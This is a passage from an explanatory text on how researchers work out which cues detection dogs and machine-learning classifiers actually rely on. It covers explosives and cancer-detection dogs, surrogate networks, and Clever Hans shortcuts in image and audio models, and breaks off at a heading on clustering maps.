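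The finding that PVC and credit cards give off 2-ethyl-1-hexanol is a good reason not to train dogs on it, but it doesn't show that dogs trained on C-4 ignore it, because their training may not have included such items. However, working dogs constantly search places full of plastic, and a dog that alerted to 2-ethyl-1-hexanol alone would give many false alarms. Its handler would retrain it or stop using it. Certified dogs may therefore be ones that have learned not to respond to this chemical by itself, whatever they first learned from C-4.

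Sample size probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Harper and colleagues don't report how many dogs their result is based on, so its precision is unknown. The Purdue trials used 33 dogs, which is a large sample for this field. If none of the 33 had responded to a component, up to about 9% of dogs in the wider population might still respond to it. A sample of that size could therefore easily miss a component that a few dogs use, but probably not one that most dogs use.

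Differences in training are a more promising explanation. The Florida group was also studying and developing non-explosive training aids, and dogs trained with an aid containing 2-ethyl-1-hexanol could be expected to alert to that compound. Neither group reports breaking down its results by what each dog had trained on, so this is a guess, but the piperonal results make it plausible.

The groups may also have presented the components at different concentrations. A dog could miss a component that is too faint or fail to recognise one that is too strong.

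### Concentration and the generalisation gradient

Animals usually respond to stimuli that resemble the one they trained on, and respond less as the resemblance decreases. A graph of this decline is called a generalisation gradient, and is typically a bell-shaped curve that peaks at or near the training stimulus. The wider the curve, the more variation the animal accepts. In one experiment that Moser and colleagues review, dogs learned to detect 1-pentanol, an alcohol with five carbon atoms. They had the most trouble telling it apart from alcohols with one carbon more or fewer, and less trouble as the difference grew.

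A dog that alerts to 2-ethyl-1-hexanol may have learned to use it to detect C-4, or the compound may only smell enough like something the dog did learn. An alert rate well below the rate for the whole substance is especially hard to interpret, because it could mean that the compound smells partly familiar to every dog or that a few dogs rely on it completely. Results for individual dogs would help to distinguish these cases.

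More training with a single sample also tends to narrow the curve. When trainers withhold reward for a similar odour, the peak can move away from that odour (peak shift), and the animal may respond less to its original target. A dog that had learned to ignore plastics might therefore respond less to 2-ethyl-1-hexanol than a dog that had just finished its first lessons with C-4, though neither side of the dispute tested this.

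Dogs also respond less as the concentration of an odour moves away from the one they were trained on. *Can Concentration-varied Secondary Target Training Improve Generalisation Across Primary Target Concentrations* (Bhasin, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which dogs were trained to detect isoamyl acetate at one concentration. At a tenth of that concentration, they responded no more than they did to clean air. The vapour was still well above the level other dogs had detected, so the dogs could probably smell it but did not treat it as the target.

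In Bhasin's own experiment, dogs learned to detect cinnamaldehyde and hexanoic acid at one concentration each, and two of them were then tested, without reward, on higher concentrations of both. Both dogs responded to the stronger hexanoic acid more often than to non-targets but less often than to the concentration they knew. They treated the stronger cinnamaldehyde much like a non-target. The experiment shows that dogs can fail to respond to a target chemical when its concentration is higher than in training, but two dogs are too few to show how common this is. The same effect may explain why the certified dogs in Aviles-Rosa and colleagues' study missed 13 kg of explosive after practising on 30 g.

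A component test therefore needs to present each chemical at the concentration it has in the vapour of the whole substance, and preferably at several nearby concentrations too. Putting more liquid in the container may make no difference. In Kitts's trials with nitromethane, a liquid explosive, the amount had no significant effect on detection once there was enough to saturate the air in the container, which took less than a millilitre.

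### When a mixture has a smell of its own

Animals can process a mixture configurally, or they can process it elementally, recognising its components. According to Moser and colleagues, dogs do both. Configural processing becomes more likely as the number of components grows, so it is a serious possibility for a substance like C-4. Dogs that have learned a mixture of two chemicals generalise better to each one when the two have dissimilar molecules, perhaps because similar molecules compete for the same receptors in the nose.

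A single component can also dominate, as conspicuous features do under the simple learning rule described earlier. Psychologists call this overshadowing. A chemical with a high concentration or vapour pressure may overshadow a fainter one that would have been a good signal by itself. Dogs that ignore a component after training on the mixture may therefore still be able to smell it and learn it.

These processes should produce different results when the investigator removes a component. If methyl benzoate overshadows everything else in street cocaine, removing it should nearly abolish the response, while removing any other component should have little effect. If the response is configural, removing any of several components could weaken it. Tests of single components can reveal a dominant one, but they can't distinguish a configural response from reliance on a component that the chemist missed.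 Kitts's conclusion about C-4 has this weakness, because the dogs responded best to the whole mixture, as they would whether they were using its combination of VOCs or one VOC that was not among those tested.

### Training on one component and meeting the mixture

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by reversing the experiment. They train a dog on only one chemical, so they know which chemical it learned to detect, and then test whether the dog still finds it in a mixture.

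Moser and colleagues report such an experiment with ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of many home-made bombs. Fifteen dogs trained on the pure chemical and were then tested on realistic variants. They were correct 66.7% of the time with fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate, 68.9% with ammonium nitrate mixed with flaked aluminium, and 73.3% with ammonium nitrate mixed with soil. Accuracy varied widely between dogs. In a similar experiment with potassium chlorate, only 6 of 16 dogs reached 75% correct on mixtures that contained it. In both experiments, the dogs' response to the chemical was unreliable when it was mixed with other substances.

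A result from Harper and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. They observed that dogs trained on real explosives had difficulty finding non-explosive training aids, while dogs trained on the aids had little trouble finding real explosives. The dogs trained on explosives may have learned a combination of components, or a single component, that the aids lacked, while those trained on the aids may have learned something that was still recognisable in the explosive. But some of the aids were poor imitations. The ones made with petroleum jelly gave off no significant odour beyond that of the jelly, so a dog trained on real explosives had little to recognise.

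These results show why an alert to a component doesn't identify the whole learned feature. A dog that has learned C-4 may alert to one of its components, but a dog trained on that component may still miss C-4. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend testing any proposed training aid in both directions, and also against harmless odours that contain the same component. Organisations that can't easily obtain TNT turn to substitutes, whose smell may not match. In *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches*, dogs found TNT less often than other explosives, and their handlers said that they had little access to it for training. The researchers had not measured how often each dog had practised with TNT, so they could not say how much limited access contributed.

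Hall and Wynne (2018), in *Odor mixture training enhances dogs' olfactory detection of Home-Made Explosive precursors*, tested whether training determines how dogs process a mixture. A machine made a new blend of up to five odours for each trial. A dog earned food by keeping its nose in the port if the blend contained ammonium nitrate and withdrawing its nose if it didn't. Two dogs trained on changing mixtures with and without ammonium nitrate. Two others trained on pure ammonium nitrate and learned to ignore mixtures that lacked it. The pairs then swapped training methods and learned to detect hydrogen peroxide.

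In this experiment, whether a dog could pick a component out of a mixture depended on how it had earned food in training. After training on the pure chemical, the dogs' hit rate dropped sharply when the target appeared in a mixture. After training on mixtures, there was no such drop, even with background odours that were new to the dogs. The researchers also ran sessions with no odours in the machine, to check that the dogs weren't responding to the click of a valve. There were only four dogs, but each experienced both methods, so differences between them can't easily account for the result.

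Training dogs on several forms of an explosive isn't always enough for them to recognise it in a mixture. Dorman, Foster and Lazarowski (2021), in *Training with Multiple Structurally Related Odorants Fails to Improve Generalization*, trained five dogs on two forms of ammonium nitrate and another five on six forms. They then had the dogs choose between ammonium nitrate mixed with aluminium and aluminium alone. The groups chose correctly 56% and 54% of the time, neither significantly better than the 50% expected by chance.

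The difference may lie in what the dogs had to ignore. In Hall and Wynne's mixture training, only the target consistently distinguished rewarded mixtures from unrewarded ones. In the experiment by Dorman and colleagues, the unrewarded odours were chemically unrelated to ammonium nitrate, so dogs could succeed without isolating any one component. But part of the failure was a general decline in accuracy and not a specific problem with the mixture. The dogs' accuracy on familiar odours fell to about 63% during the test sessions, although they had needed more than 80% in a session to qualify.

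The two experiments also differed in how the dogs were rewarded. Dorman and colleagues gave no food on probe trials, so that dogs couldn't learn the new odour during the test. Hall and Wynne gave food after every response to mixtures with new odours, right or wrong, to keep the dogs working. Rewarding only correct responses would have trained the dogs further during the test.

### Odours that have nothing to do with the target

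In real searches, an explosive may lie beside fuel, food or cleaning products. *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability* (Becher, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such smells hide TNT from dogs. In more than 1,150 runs, eight dogs searched rows of six boxes, one of which contained TNT. In runs that tested masking, all six boxes contained either petroleum vapour or n-decane, a single chemical similar to some of those in petroleum. The researchers used a low concentration of 5 to 15 parts per million and a high one of several hundred. To prevent cueing, the handlers did not know where the TNT was and turned their backs while the dogs searched.

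Neither substance significantly impaired detection at either concentration. This is encouraging, but it doesn't contradict the ammonium nitrate results. All eight dogs first had to find TNT without a masking odour in at least 90% of runs. Over several weeks they then searched for it with each masking odour, at the low concentration before the high one, and earned food for correct alerts. So they had many chances to learn what TNT smells like in petroleum, whereas the dogs tested on ammonium nitrate mixtures had no such practice. Each masking odour was also the same in all six boxes, so it gave no clue to where the TNT was and was perhaps easier to ignore.

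When dogs repeatedly alerted to a box that was supposed to be empty, Becher and colleagues took the unusual precaution of swabbing it and analysing the swab for TNT. They found traces of TNT on every such box, so the dogs' alerts were correct.

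## Cancer-detection dogs: when the target odour is unknown

Unlike trainers of explosives dogs, trainers of cancer-detection dogs have no pure target to analyse. They collect urine, breath or sweat from patients and from people without the disease, and reward the dog for choosing the patients' samples. They hope that cancer changes the body's chemistry in a way that many patients share and that a dog can smell, but nobody knows which compounds would make up such an odour. Every sample also carries the donor's own smell and traces of diet, medicines and the place it came from, and the dog could earn its reward by responding to any of these.

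### Dogs that learned the donors

*Key considerations for the experimental training and evaluation of cancer odour detection* (Elliker, Sommerville and colleagues, 2014) describes an attempt to train ten dogs to recognise prostate cancer in urine. A hospital in Cambridge supplied training samples from 50 men with cancer and 67 without. The dogs first learned to indicate a cancer sample among empty tubes. Three went on to rows of one cancer sample and several controls, and two of these, dogs A and B, learned to pick out the cancer sample more often than chance. Samples from new donors arrived only in small batches, so the dogs smelled urine from the same men several times.

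The final tests were double-blind and used only urine from men whose samples the dog had never smelled. Each row held one cancer sample and three controls, so a dog guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

| Dog | Samples | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| A | Later training, some donors familiar | 75.8% of 99 |
| A | Test 1, new donors | 2 of 15 |
| A | Test 2, new donors, after eight more months of training | 2 of 16 |
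| B | Later training, some donors familiar | 41.6% of 48 |
| B | Test 3, new donors | 4 of 16 |

The team had been convinced that dog A could detect cancer. Their most likely explanation for its failure is that the dogs had memorised individual men. In training, if a man's urine had earned a dog food once, it always would again, so his personal smell predicted the reward perfectly. The cancer samples in the 30 runs before Test 1 came from 12 men, and dog A needed to remember only those 12 smells to score as it did. Earlier research had shown that dogs can remember at least ten odours, but the team had expected to have more donors than a dog could remember. The first stage of training may have contributed to the problem, because a dog can choose between urine and empty tubes without learning how cancer changes urine.

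A small check during training had misled the team. Dog A was given eight new cancer samples and 11 new controls, and chose correctly in 6 of 8 rows. This could have been luck, but memory could also have helped. Each row had one cancer sample and at least two controls, so eight rows needed at least 16 controls. Since only 11 were new, some controls must have appeared twice or come from familiar men, and the dog could have ruled those out by memory.

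Other explanations for the failure are weaker. In Test 1, nobody present knew the answers, so the handler rewarded every choice, and the dog may have abandoned its strategy because it no longer affected the reward. But dog A did no better in Test 2, when a referee at another site held the answers and told the handler over a speakerphone which choices to reward. If cancer and harmless enlargement of the prostate smelled too much alike, training would have been difficult too, unless the dog was relying on memory. Age is also an unlikely cue. The cancer patients in Tests 2 and 3 were on average six years older than the controls, so a dog that had learned to choose older men should have beaten chance.

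Dogs A and B smelled urine from the same 64 men in Tests 2 and 3, and Elliker and colleagues compared their choices using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The dogs' kappa was −0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to 0.05). If both dogs had learned the same proxy, such as a medicine common among patients, they should have tended to choose the same men even when they were wrong. The team concluded that the dogs were using different cues. However, two dogs choosing at random would also have a kappa near zero, so the result is evidence against a shared cue but doesn't show that either dog was using any cue.

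Dogs have apparently memorised samples in other work too. In *Scent detection dogs as a novel method for oestrus detection*, dogs learned to tell whether training samples came from Tasmanian devils in heat, but did poorly on new samples. Dogs trained to detect pregnancy in polar bears had the same problem. Elliker and colleagues suggest that trainers might notice memorisation during training from which nostril a dog uses, because dogs tend to sniff a new odour with the right nostril and shift to the left as the odour becomes familiar.

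### Dogs that recognised new donors

Other cancer dogs have done much better. In a 2004 experiment described in *eNose technologies in the detection of cancer*, six dogs detected bladder cancer from urine 41% of the time, compared with 14% expected by chance. In *Transcutaneous canine breast cancer detection in Tunisia*, one dog took a double-blind test on cloths that women had worn on the breast overnight. It indicated 84% of the samples from 100 breast cancer patients (its sensitivity) and passed over 81% of those from 100 healthy volunteers (its specificity).

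*Olfactory Science and Technology in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Hegazi, Monari and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results for prostate cancer. One dog reached about 91% sensitivity and specificity. In an Italian project with more than 900 participants, sensitivity was above 98% and specificity above 96%. The Italian trainers started with healthy young people as controls and gradually added people of different ages and people with other diseases. Hegazi and colleagues attribute the failure in Cambridge to repeated exposure to the same samples.

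A dog is unlikely to have memorised hundreds of donors if the tests did not reuse training samples, but some early cancer studies may have reused them. Results also vary. *Non-Invasive Detection of Tumors by Volatile Organic Compounds in Urine* cites lung cancer dogs with a sensitivity of 56 to 76% but a specificity of 8.3 to 33.3%. These dogs alerted to at least two-thirds of the controls, so their alerts were of little use.

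Cattet, Retornaz and colleagues (2026), in *Dogs' Detection of Symptomatic and Asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 by Non-Working Dogs*, saw signs of both memorisation and generalisation in the same animals. They first gave eight dogs one sample at a time and trained them to stand and stare if it came from someone with COVID-19 and to sit if it didn't. After up to four months, the dogs were right only 40 to 70% of the time on familiar donors, and some seemed to have memorised what to do for particular samples. The researchers then placed one infected sample in a row with five uninfected ones. Seven dogs learned this version within two days and found 71.4% of samples from new people with the Delta variant, compared with the researchers' chance figure of about 16.5%.

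That comparison may be too generous, because the reported specificity was only 50.7%. If the dogs indicated about half of the uninfected samples, a dog with no ability would have found about half of the infected ones, not a sixth. Each uninfected sample also appeared twice on average for each dog, while each infected sample appeared once, so a preference for unfamiliar smells would have helped. That preference should also have helped the next day, when the infected samples were new again and came from people with the Omicron variant. But the dogs did much worse on those, so novelty was probably not their main cue.

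A dog that succeeds with new donors hasn't simply memorised individuals, but it may still be using a proxy that many patients share. The Tunisian patients came from a hospital's oncology department and the controls were healthy volunteers. Such groups may differ in medication, stress and general health as well as cancer status. A dog that had learned one of these differences would pass a test on any number of new donors, as long as the researchers recruited them in the same way.

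### A network trained to copy the dogs

Guest, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility of integrating canine olfaction with chemical and microbial profiling of urine*, tried to find out what Florin and Midas, two dogs trained to detect prostate cancer, were smelling. The dogs had trained on samples from a British hospital. They practised on urine from 5 American men with aggressive cancer and 15 controls, then took a double-blind test on 7 new patients and 21 new controls. The controls were men whose biopsies had found no cancer, though most of them probably had some other prostate condition.

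Each dog found 5 of the 7 patients, a sensitivity of 71.4%. Florin correctly passed over 16 of 21 controls (76.2%) and Midas 14 of 20 (70%). A dog that chose wrongly got a second attempt with that sample removed, so a guessing dog would find the patient in half of the rows. It would find five or more of the seven patients about 23% of the time, but it would also choose nearly nine controls on average. Florin chose five and Midas six, so the dogs were probably doing more than guessing, although seven patients are too few to say how much more. The researchers changed the reward rules partway through, after deciding that the original ones encouraged false alarms.

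The team analysed vapour from 36 men's urine by GC-MS and found more than 1,157 VOCs, far too many to present to a dog one at a time. They therefore used a small neural network as a surrogate model, a simpler or more accessible model that investigators train to copy a detector's responses and then inspect in its place.

The network's input was the GC-MS record of a sample, a list of nearly 9,000 numbers showing how much material left the instrument's column at each moment. It was trained to predict the dogs' response to that sample, positive or negative, whether or not the dogs were right. A preliminary network relied most on material that emerged between 10 and 14 minutes, so the researchers discarded the rest of the record and kept 205 numbers. They then trained a new network, with 32 units between its inputs and outputs, on 808 examples until its typical error on those examples was 0.15,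 for outputs from 0 to 1.

To see what this network had learned, the researchers pruned it. They started at the "positive" output and removed the weaker connections, leaving the strongest route back through the middle units to the inputs. The route ended at a peak in the GC-MS record at about 13.1 minutes. More material at that point made a "positive" output more likely.

A second method used another network, trained to reproduce the GC-MS records of samples that the dogs had rejected. When given the record of a sample the dogs had chosen, this network produced the closest match it could that resembled a rejected sample's record. Subtracting the match from the original left whatever was unusual about the chosen sample. The main differences were extra material at about 13.2 and 13.6 minutes and missing material at about 12.7 minutes.

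### Whether the copy uses what the dogs use

A surrogate is informative only if it predicts how the detector will respond to new inputs. Guest and colleagues give the network's error on its training examples but no accuracy for donors left out of training. The study had 50 donors, so the 808 examples must include many from the same men, and only 6 of the 36 donors in the final chemical analysis had cancer. The researchers limited the middle layer to 32 units to discourage memorisation, but that still left more than 6,600 connections. The network could have learned to recognise a few dozen men, as the dogs in Cambridge apparently did. Hegazi and colleagues warn about this problem in research on electronic noses. They advise against splitting one patient's measurements between the training and test data, and recommend using only the training data to choose which inputs to keep.

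A surrogate that predicts every response may still use different features from the detector. If the levels of two compounds rise and fall together across the samples, a dog might respond to one and the network to the other. The network may also use something that the dogs never smelled, because the chemists heated the urine to 80 °C before collecting the vapour. They wanted the analysis to include everything available to the dogs at room temperature, but heat can also release compounds that would otherwise stay in the liquid.

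The two inspection methods agree, but this is only weak support because both used the same few donors. The second method doesn't point to a single compound either. The peak near 13.2 minutes stood out in three of the five samples that the paper illustrates, while the other two were unusual for what they lacked.

A peak also has to be identified. A computer can compare its fragments with a library of known compounds, but Guest and colleagues caution that even a good match isn't definitive until someone runs the pure compound through the same instrument. They did not do this for the peaks the network picked out, or present any of those compounds to the dogs, so the peaks remain candidates. A direct test would be to add the suspected compound to control urine, at the concentration found in patients, and see whether the dogs then choose that sample.

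The researchers doubt that dogs respond to a fixed set of molecules. They propose that dogs recognise an overall scent character, which different mixtures can produce. This would be a kind of configural response, and it would explain why studies keep finding different cancer compounds. But studies with few patients and many compounds would produce inconsistent lists anyway. The compounds that Guest and colleagues found at higher levels in the cancer samples included trimethyl silanol, a breakdown product of silicones that could easily have come from equipment.

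### Errors that both dogs made

A dog's errors can reveal more about which feature it uses than its correct choices do. If a dog chooses a sample from a man without cancer, something in that sample may resemble what the dog has learned. If a second dog makes the same error, the resemblance is less likely to be peculiar to one dog.

The dogs Florin and Midas both wrongly chose the same two control samples, although the test was double-blind and the positions were random. Guest and colleagues looked at the bacteria in those samples. One contained a lot of a species that was absent from the cancer samples. In the other, nearly all the genetic material came from two kinds of bacteria, one of which was more common in men with cancer. Bacteria produce volatile organic compounds (VOCs), so the second finding suggests the dogs might have been responding to a bacterial smell.

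However, the coincidence is less striking than it sounds. Florin chose five controls and Midas six. If the dogs had picked at random from the same 21 men, they would have shared one or two choices on average, and at least two nearly half the time. The dogs may also have been right about these men, since a biopsy can miss a tumour and the researchers had no later records to check.

Nobody ran these two samples through GC-MS, so the chemical evidence that could help is missing. An investigator could learn from the errors by analysing both samples for anything they shared with the patients' samples but not with the controls that the dogs rejected. Giving the dogs fresh portions of the same urine, among new samples, would show whether they repeated the errors. Shared errors are most useful for choosing the next probe.

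### Correlating choices with breath compounds

Investigators can also look for compounds whose concentration correlates with the dogs' choices, without building a surrogate. Buszewski, Ligor and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of volatile lung cancer markers by gas chromatography–mass spectrometry*, collected breath from 29 lung cancer patients and 44 healthy volunteers. Their dogs searched rows containing one patient's sample and four controls, with a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 82.4%. The dogs indicated some patients more often than others, so the researchers could then compare the patients with each other and look for compounds that were more concentrated in the breath of those indicated more often.

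The dogs' choices had a correlation of 0.97 with the amount of 2-pentanone and 0.85 with the amount of ethyl acetate, where 1 would be a perfect match. For 1-propanol the correlation was −0.98, so the dogs were least likely to indicate the patients with the most of it. 1-propanol was the only compound that appeared in patients' breath and never in healthy people's. A chemist would therefore have considered it the best candidate for a sign of lung cancer, but the dogs were apparently not using it as one.

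The correlations can't show what the dogs were using instead. If two compounds have correlations of 0.97 and −0.98 with the same set of choices, their correlation with each other must be between −0.9 and −1. Patients with a lot of 2-pentanone therefore had little 1-propanol. The dogs could have been attracted by the first, put off by the second, or responding to a third compound that varied with both. More precise measurement of the same breath would not separate these confounded features, but testing the dogs on samples with one compound added would. Buszewski and colleagues accept that the dogs' cue is still unknown and might not be a breath odour.

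### Analysing what the dogs have sorted

Pleil, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *How do cancer-sniffing dogs sort biological samples?*, searched for any chemical difference between the samples that dogs had picked out as cancer and those they had rejected. Off-duty firefighters with no cancer diagnosis wore hospital masks for about ten minutes and posted them to a Canadian company, CancerDogs. Four dogs sniffed the masks in separate sessions. The researchers analysed ten masks that all four dogs had classed as cancer and ten that all four had classed as healthy.

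Nobody knew whether the dogs were right, so the study can't measure their accuracy. This doesn't matter for finding out what they respond to, because a cue should differ between chosen and rejected masks even if the dogs were wrong. Using only unanimous decisions also removes some of the noise from individual dogs.

The researchers washed material off the masks and analysed it with GC-MS, which detected 44 usable chemical signals, and liquid chromatography-mass spectrometry (LC-MS), which detected 345. LC-MS carries the sample in a liquid, so it can analyse molecules that barely evaporate. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each set of signals to separate the two groups of masks. Such a model can separate groups that differ only by chance when there are more signals than masks, so they compared each model with 1,000 models fitted to randomly shuffled labels. The LC-MS model did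 better than the shuffled ones, but the component that separated the groups accounted for only 7% of the variation in the signals. The GC-MS model did no better than chance.

Pleil and colleagues suggest that the dogs were relying on heavier molecules, which leave the lungs on aerosols (tiny droplets in the breath) rather than as gas. If so, the usual search for VOCs would not find the cue. This is plausible, but the failure of GC-MS is weak evidence for it, because the masks were not designed to hold VOCs and the laboratory concentrated its extracts under a stream of nitrogen, which could have removed volatile compounds still present when the dogs sniffed. In Physics World's *Getting inside a dog's nose with mass spectrometry* (2020), Pleil adds that some molecules the dogs use might not survive LC-MS either.

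Of the 36 LC-MS signals that contributed most to the model, ten matched fatty substances and related compounds that the body makes. The other 26 belonged to polyethylene glycols, which are common in plastics and personal care products and could have come from the masks or from something the firefighters had used. The dogs may have ignored these compounds, in which case the model found a difference that had nothing to do with their decisions. Or they may have been sorting the masks partly by traces of personal care products.

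### Markers that the dogs never smelled

Researchers can avoid the differences between human donors by growing the samples in a laboratory. For *Trained Scent Dog Detection and GC-MS Analysis of Volatile Organic Compounds* (2026), Kokocińska-Alexandre, Woszczyło and colleagues infected mouse cells with a mouse coronavirus and left others uninfected. Two dogs then searched, under double-blind conditions, rows that each contained one infected sample, three uninfected samples and an empty vial. The dogs found the infected sample in 38 of 40 runs.

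The cells came from 15 flasks, but the researchers pooled the infected flasks into one batch and the uninfected flasks into another before dividing them into hundreds of vials. The dogs were therefore trained and tested on the same two batches, in effect one infected donor and one healthy donor. They could have relied on any other difference between the batches, such as something that came in with the virus stock, instead of the infection. Testing the dogs on cultures infected on another day would have shown whether they had learned more than the smell of a single batch. Lazarowski and colleagues recommend testing detection dogs in general on fresh samples from a different source.

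The GC-MS analysis used two vials from each batch. It found 3-heptanone in both infected vials and in neither uninfected one. Several other compounds, including nonanal and acetophenone, were present at higher levels in the infected vials. A statistical classifier trained on these measurements was right 82% of the time on average, but so few vials provide only weak evidence about other infected cultures.

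Kokocińska-Alexandre and colleagues describe the compounds as "likely responsible" for the dogs' success, but they didn't test any of them on the dogs. They hypothesised that dogs recognise changes in the proportions of common compounds and don't need a unique marker. 3-heptanone was present only in infected cultures, so the dogs could have used it as a unique marker, but its presence doesn't show that they did.

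This case would have been much easier to settle than cancer, because the researchers had two trained dogs, hundreds of nearly identical uninfected samples and a short list of candidate compounds. They could have added 3-heptanone to uninfected culture, at the concentration measured in the infected vials, to see whether the dogs chose it. If the dogs had ignored it, the researchers could have tried the other compounds, first individually and then together in the proportions found in the infected culture.

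## Image classifiers: locating the evidence in a picture

An investigator studying an image classifier knows exactly what input it received, whereas nobody knows exactly what a cancer dog smelled. A picture is a grid of numbers, and the investigator can change any of them and run the classifier again in a fraction of a second. The classifier doesn't get tired or learn from the tests. But a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, contains about 150,000 numbers, too many to try every combination of changes. Investigators therefore narrow the search to one part or property of the picture, then alter it and see whether the output changes.

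### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers trained on a collection of 9,963 photographs with labels such as "horse", "car" and "person". One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that classifies a picture from a statistical summary of its small patches. Both did very well on test photographs, so there was no reason to suspect a problem from their scores.

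The researchers became suspicious when they made heatmaps, which colour each part of a picture according to how much it contributed to the output. For some horse photographs, the network's heatmap was brightest over the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest over the lower left corner, where a small copyright tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the tag was just as useful for classifying them.

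To confirm that the Fisher vector classifier was using the tag, the researchers cut the tag out of horse photographs. The classifier's score for "horse" fell significantly, while the network's hardly changed. The network served as a control, because more general damage to the pictures would probably have affected its score too. The researchers then pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, and the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

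The tag was therefore sufficient for "horse" on that photograph. It can't have been necessary in general, because the classifier did well on horses even though four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the classifier must also have been using something else. Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after the horse Pfungst studied. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) applies the name to any model that relies on shortcuts in its training data instead of the relevant features.

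### Masking

The simplest way to find the influential regions of a picture is to cover each region in turn. The investigator records the classifier's score for the whole picture, covers one region with grey, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls. Repeating this for every region produces a map of the drops in score.

Suppose two classifiers look at the same tagged photograph of a horse and give these invented scores for "horse":

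| Covered | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tag | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Horse | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Tag and horse | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Covering the tag lowers A's score by 0.70 and covering the horse lowers it by 0.05, so A relies mainly on the tag. B has learned something close to the "either" rule, so its score collapses when both are covered but falls by only 0.02 when the tag alone is covered and by 0.03 when the horse alone is covered. Covering one region at a time therefore makes both seem unimportant to B.

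The remedy is to cover regions in many combinations and average each region's effect on the score. For B, revealing the tag raises the score by 0.02 when the horse is visible and by 0.77 when it isn't, so the tag's average effect is 0.395. The horse's is 0.405. An image with hundreds of regions has too many combinations to try them all, so investigators cover random selections and train a surrogate model to predict the score based on which regions are visible.

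In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on sound, using silence or noise instead of the grey patch. They planted a proxy feature in recordings of emotional speech by adding a cough at a random point in every utterance labelled "happy". A model's AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

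To see whether they could locate the cough, the researchers divided each recording into tenth-of-a-second segments. They made about 3,000 copies, silencing random blocks of one, three or five segments in each until about 20 to 40% of the recording was gone. They ran the model on each copy and trained a random forest, a surrogate built from many decision trees, to predict the model's score from the remaining segments. The segments that most influenced the forest's predictions were usually the coughs. Used as a cough detector, these influence scores had an average AUC of 0.92.

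So the method recovered the planted feature, though coughs suit it well because each one occupies a definite stretch of time. Bolaños and colleagues report only this one combination of surrogate and mask for the coughs. In five other tests, on events whose positions they knew, random forests were always the best surrogates. The researchers think linear surrogates fail to capture interactions between segments, as one would with classifier B. The better mask was silence for some tasks and noise for others.

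A bright region doesn't prove that the model learned to rely on that feature in training. In the recording that the paper illustrates, a model trained without coughs also gave some weight to the cough, perhaps because it had rarely heard one. Investigators often check a map by deleting its brightest regions and seeing how far the score falls, but this check may be unreliable. It ranked the methods very differently from a ranking based on the sounds' known positions. For drum sounds, it ranked first the method that was worst at locating the drums.

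Investigators can also remove the part of the data that should matter and keep the rest. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) removed the speech from clinical recordings and trained classifiers on what was left. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. With one type of audio feature, classifiers for dysarthria, a motor speech disorder, scored 0.90 using only the silences and 0.87 using full recordings. For depression, the score was 0.74 in both cases. For one collection of Parkinson's recordings, however, it was 0.46 using the silences and 0.74 using full recordings.

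Because these classifiers were trained on silence from the start, their success shows that the silences contain information about the diagnosis, perhaps from the microphone or the room, but not that a classifier trained on full recordings would use it. The dysarthria collection also has only 15 speakers, with about three in the test set, so the scores on it are very imprecise.

### Gradient-based attribution

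Masking requires a new run for every masked copy. For a neural network, a gradient map takes much less computation. Training already uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each of the network's weights would change its error. To make a gradient map, the investigator keeps the weights fixed and calculates how a small change in each pixel would change the score for "horse". The computer runs the picture through the network, then works backwards from that score through the layers to the pixels, multiplying the effects of successive layers. The investigator then colours each pixel by the size of its gradient.

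A gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so it can miss features that the score depends on. Suppose a classifier's score is the visibility of the tag plus the visibility of the horse, capped at 1, and both are fully visible. Fading either one slightly leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero, even though the score depends entirely on these two features. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up the gradients as the whole picture fades in from black. Both features raise the score until each is half visible, and neither raises it after that, so each gets a credit of 0.5.

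Lapuschkin and colleagues made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts at the output and gives each unit that fed into it a share of the score, called its relevance, in proportion to what the unit contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The calculation continues back to the pixels, whose relevances add up to the original score.

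All these methods show where the evidence is but not what it is. If they highlight a horse's flank, the classifier could be using its shape, colour or texture. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) adds that attribution methods can miss a reliance on size, position or overall colour, and can't highlight something that is absent from the image.

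A heatmap can also look sensible without reflecting anything the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in two ways in their 2018 paper *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and makes a new map at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. The second test compares maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels.

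Plain gradient maps passed these tests, as did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarser map from one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient calculation to pass back only positive signals, failed because its maps still outlined the object after most of the weights were randomized. It behaves much like an edge detector, and people readily accept the outline of a bird as the reason for the answer "bird". Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still be brightest in the wrong place.

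### Clustering many maps

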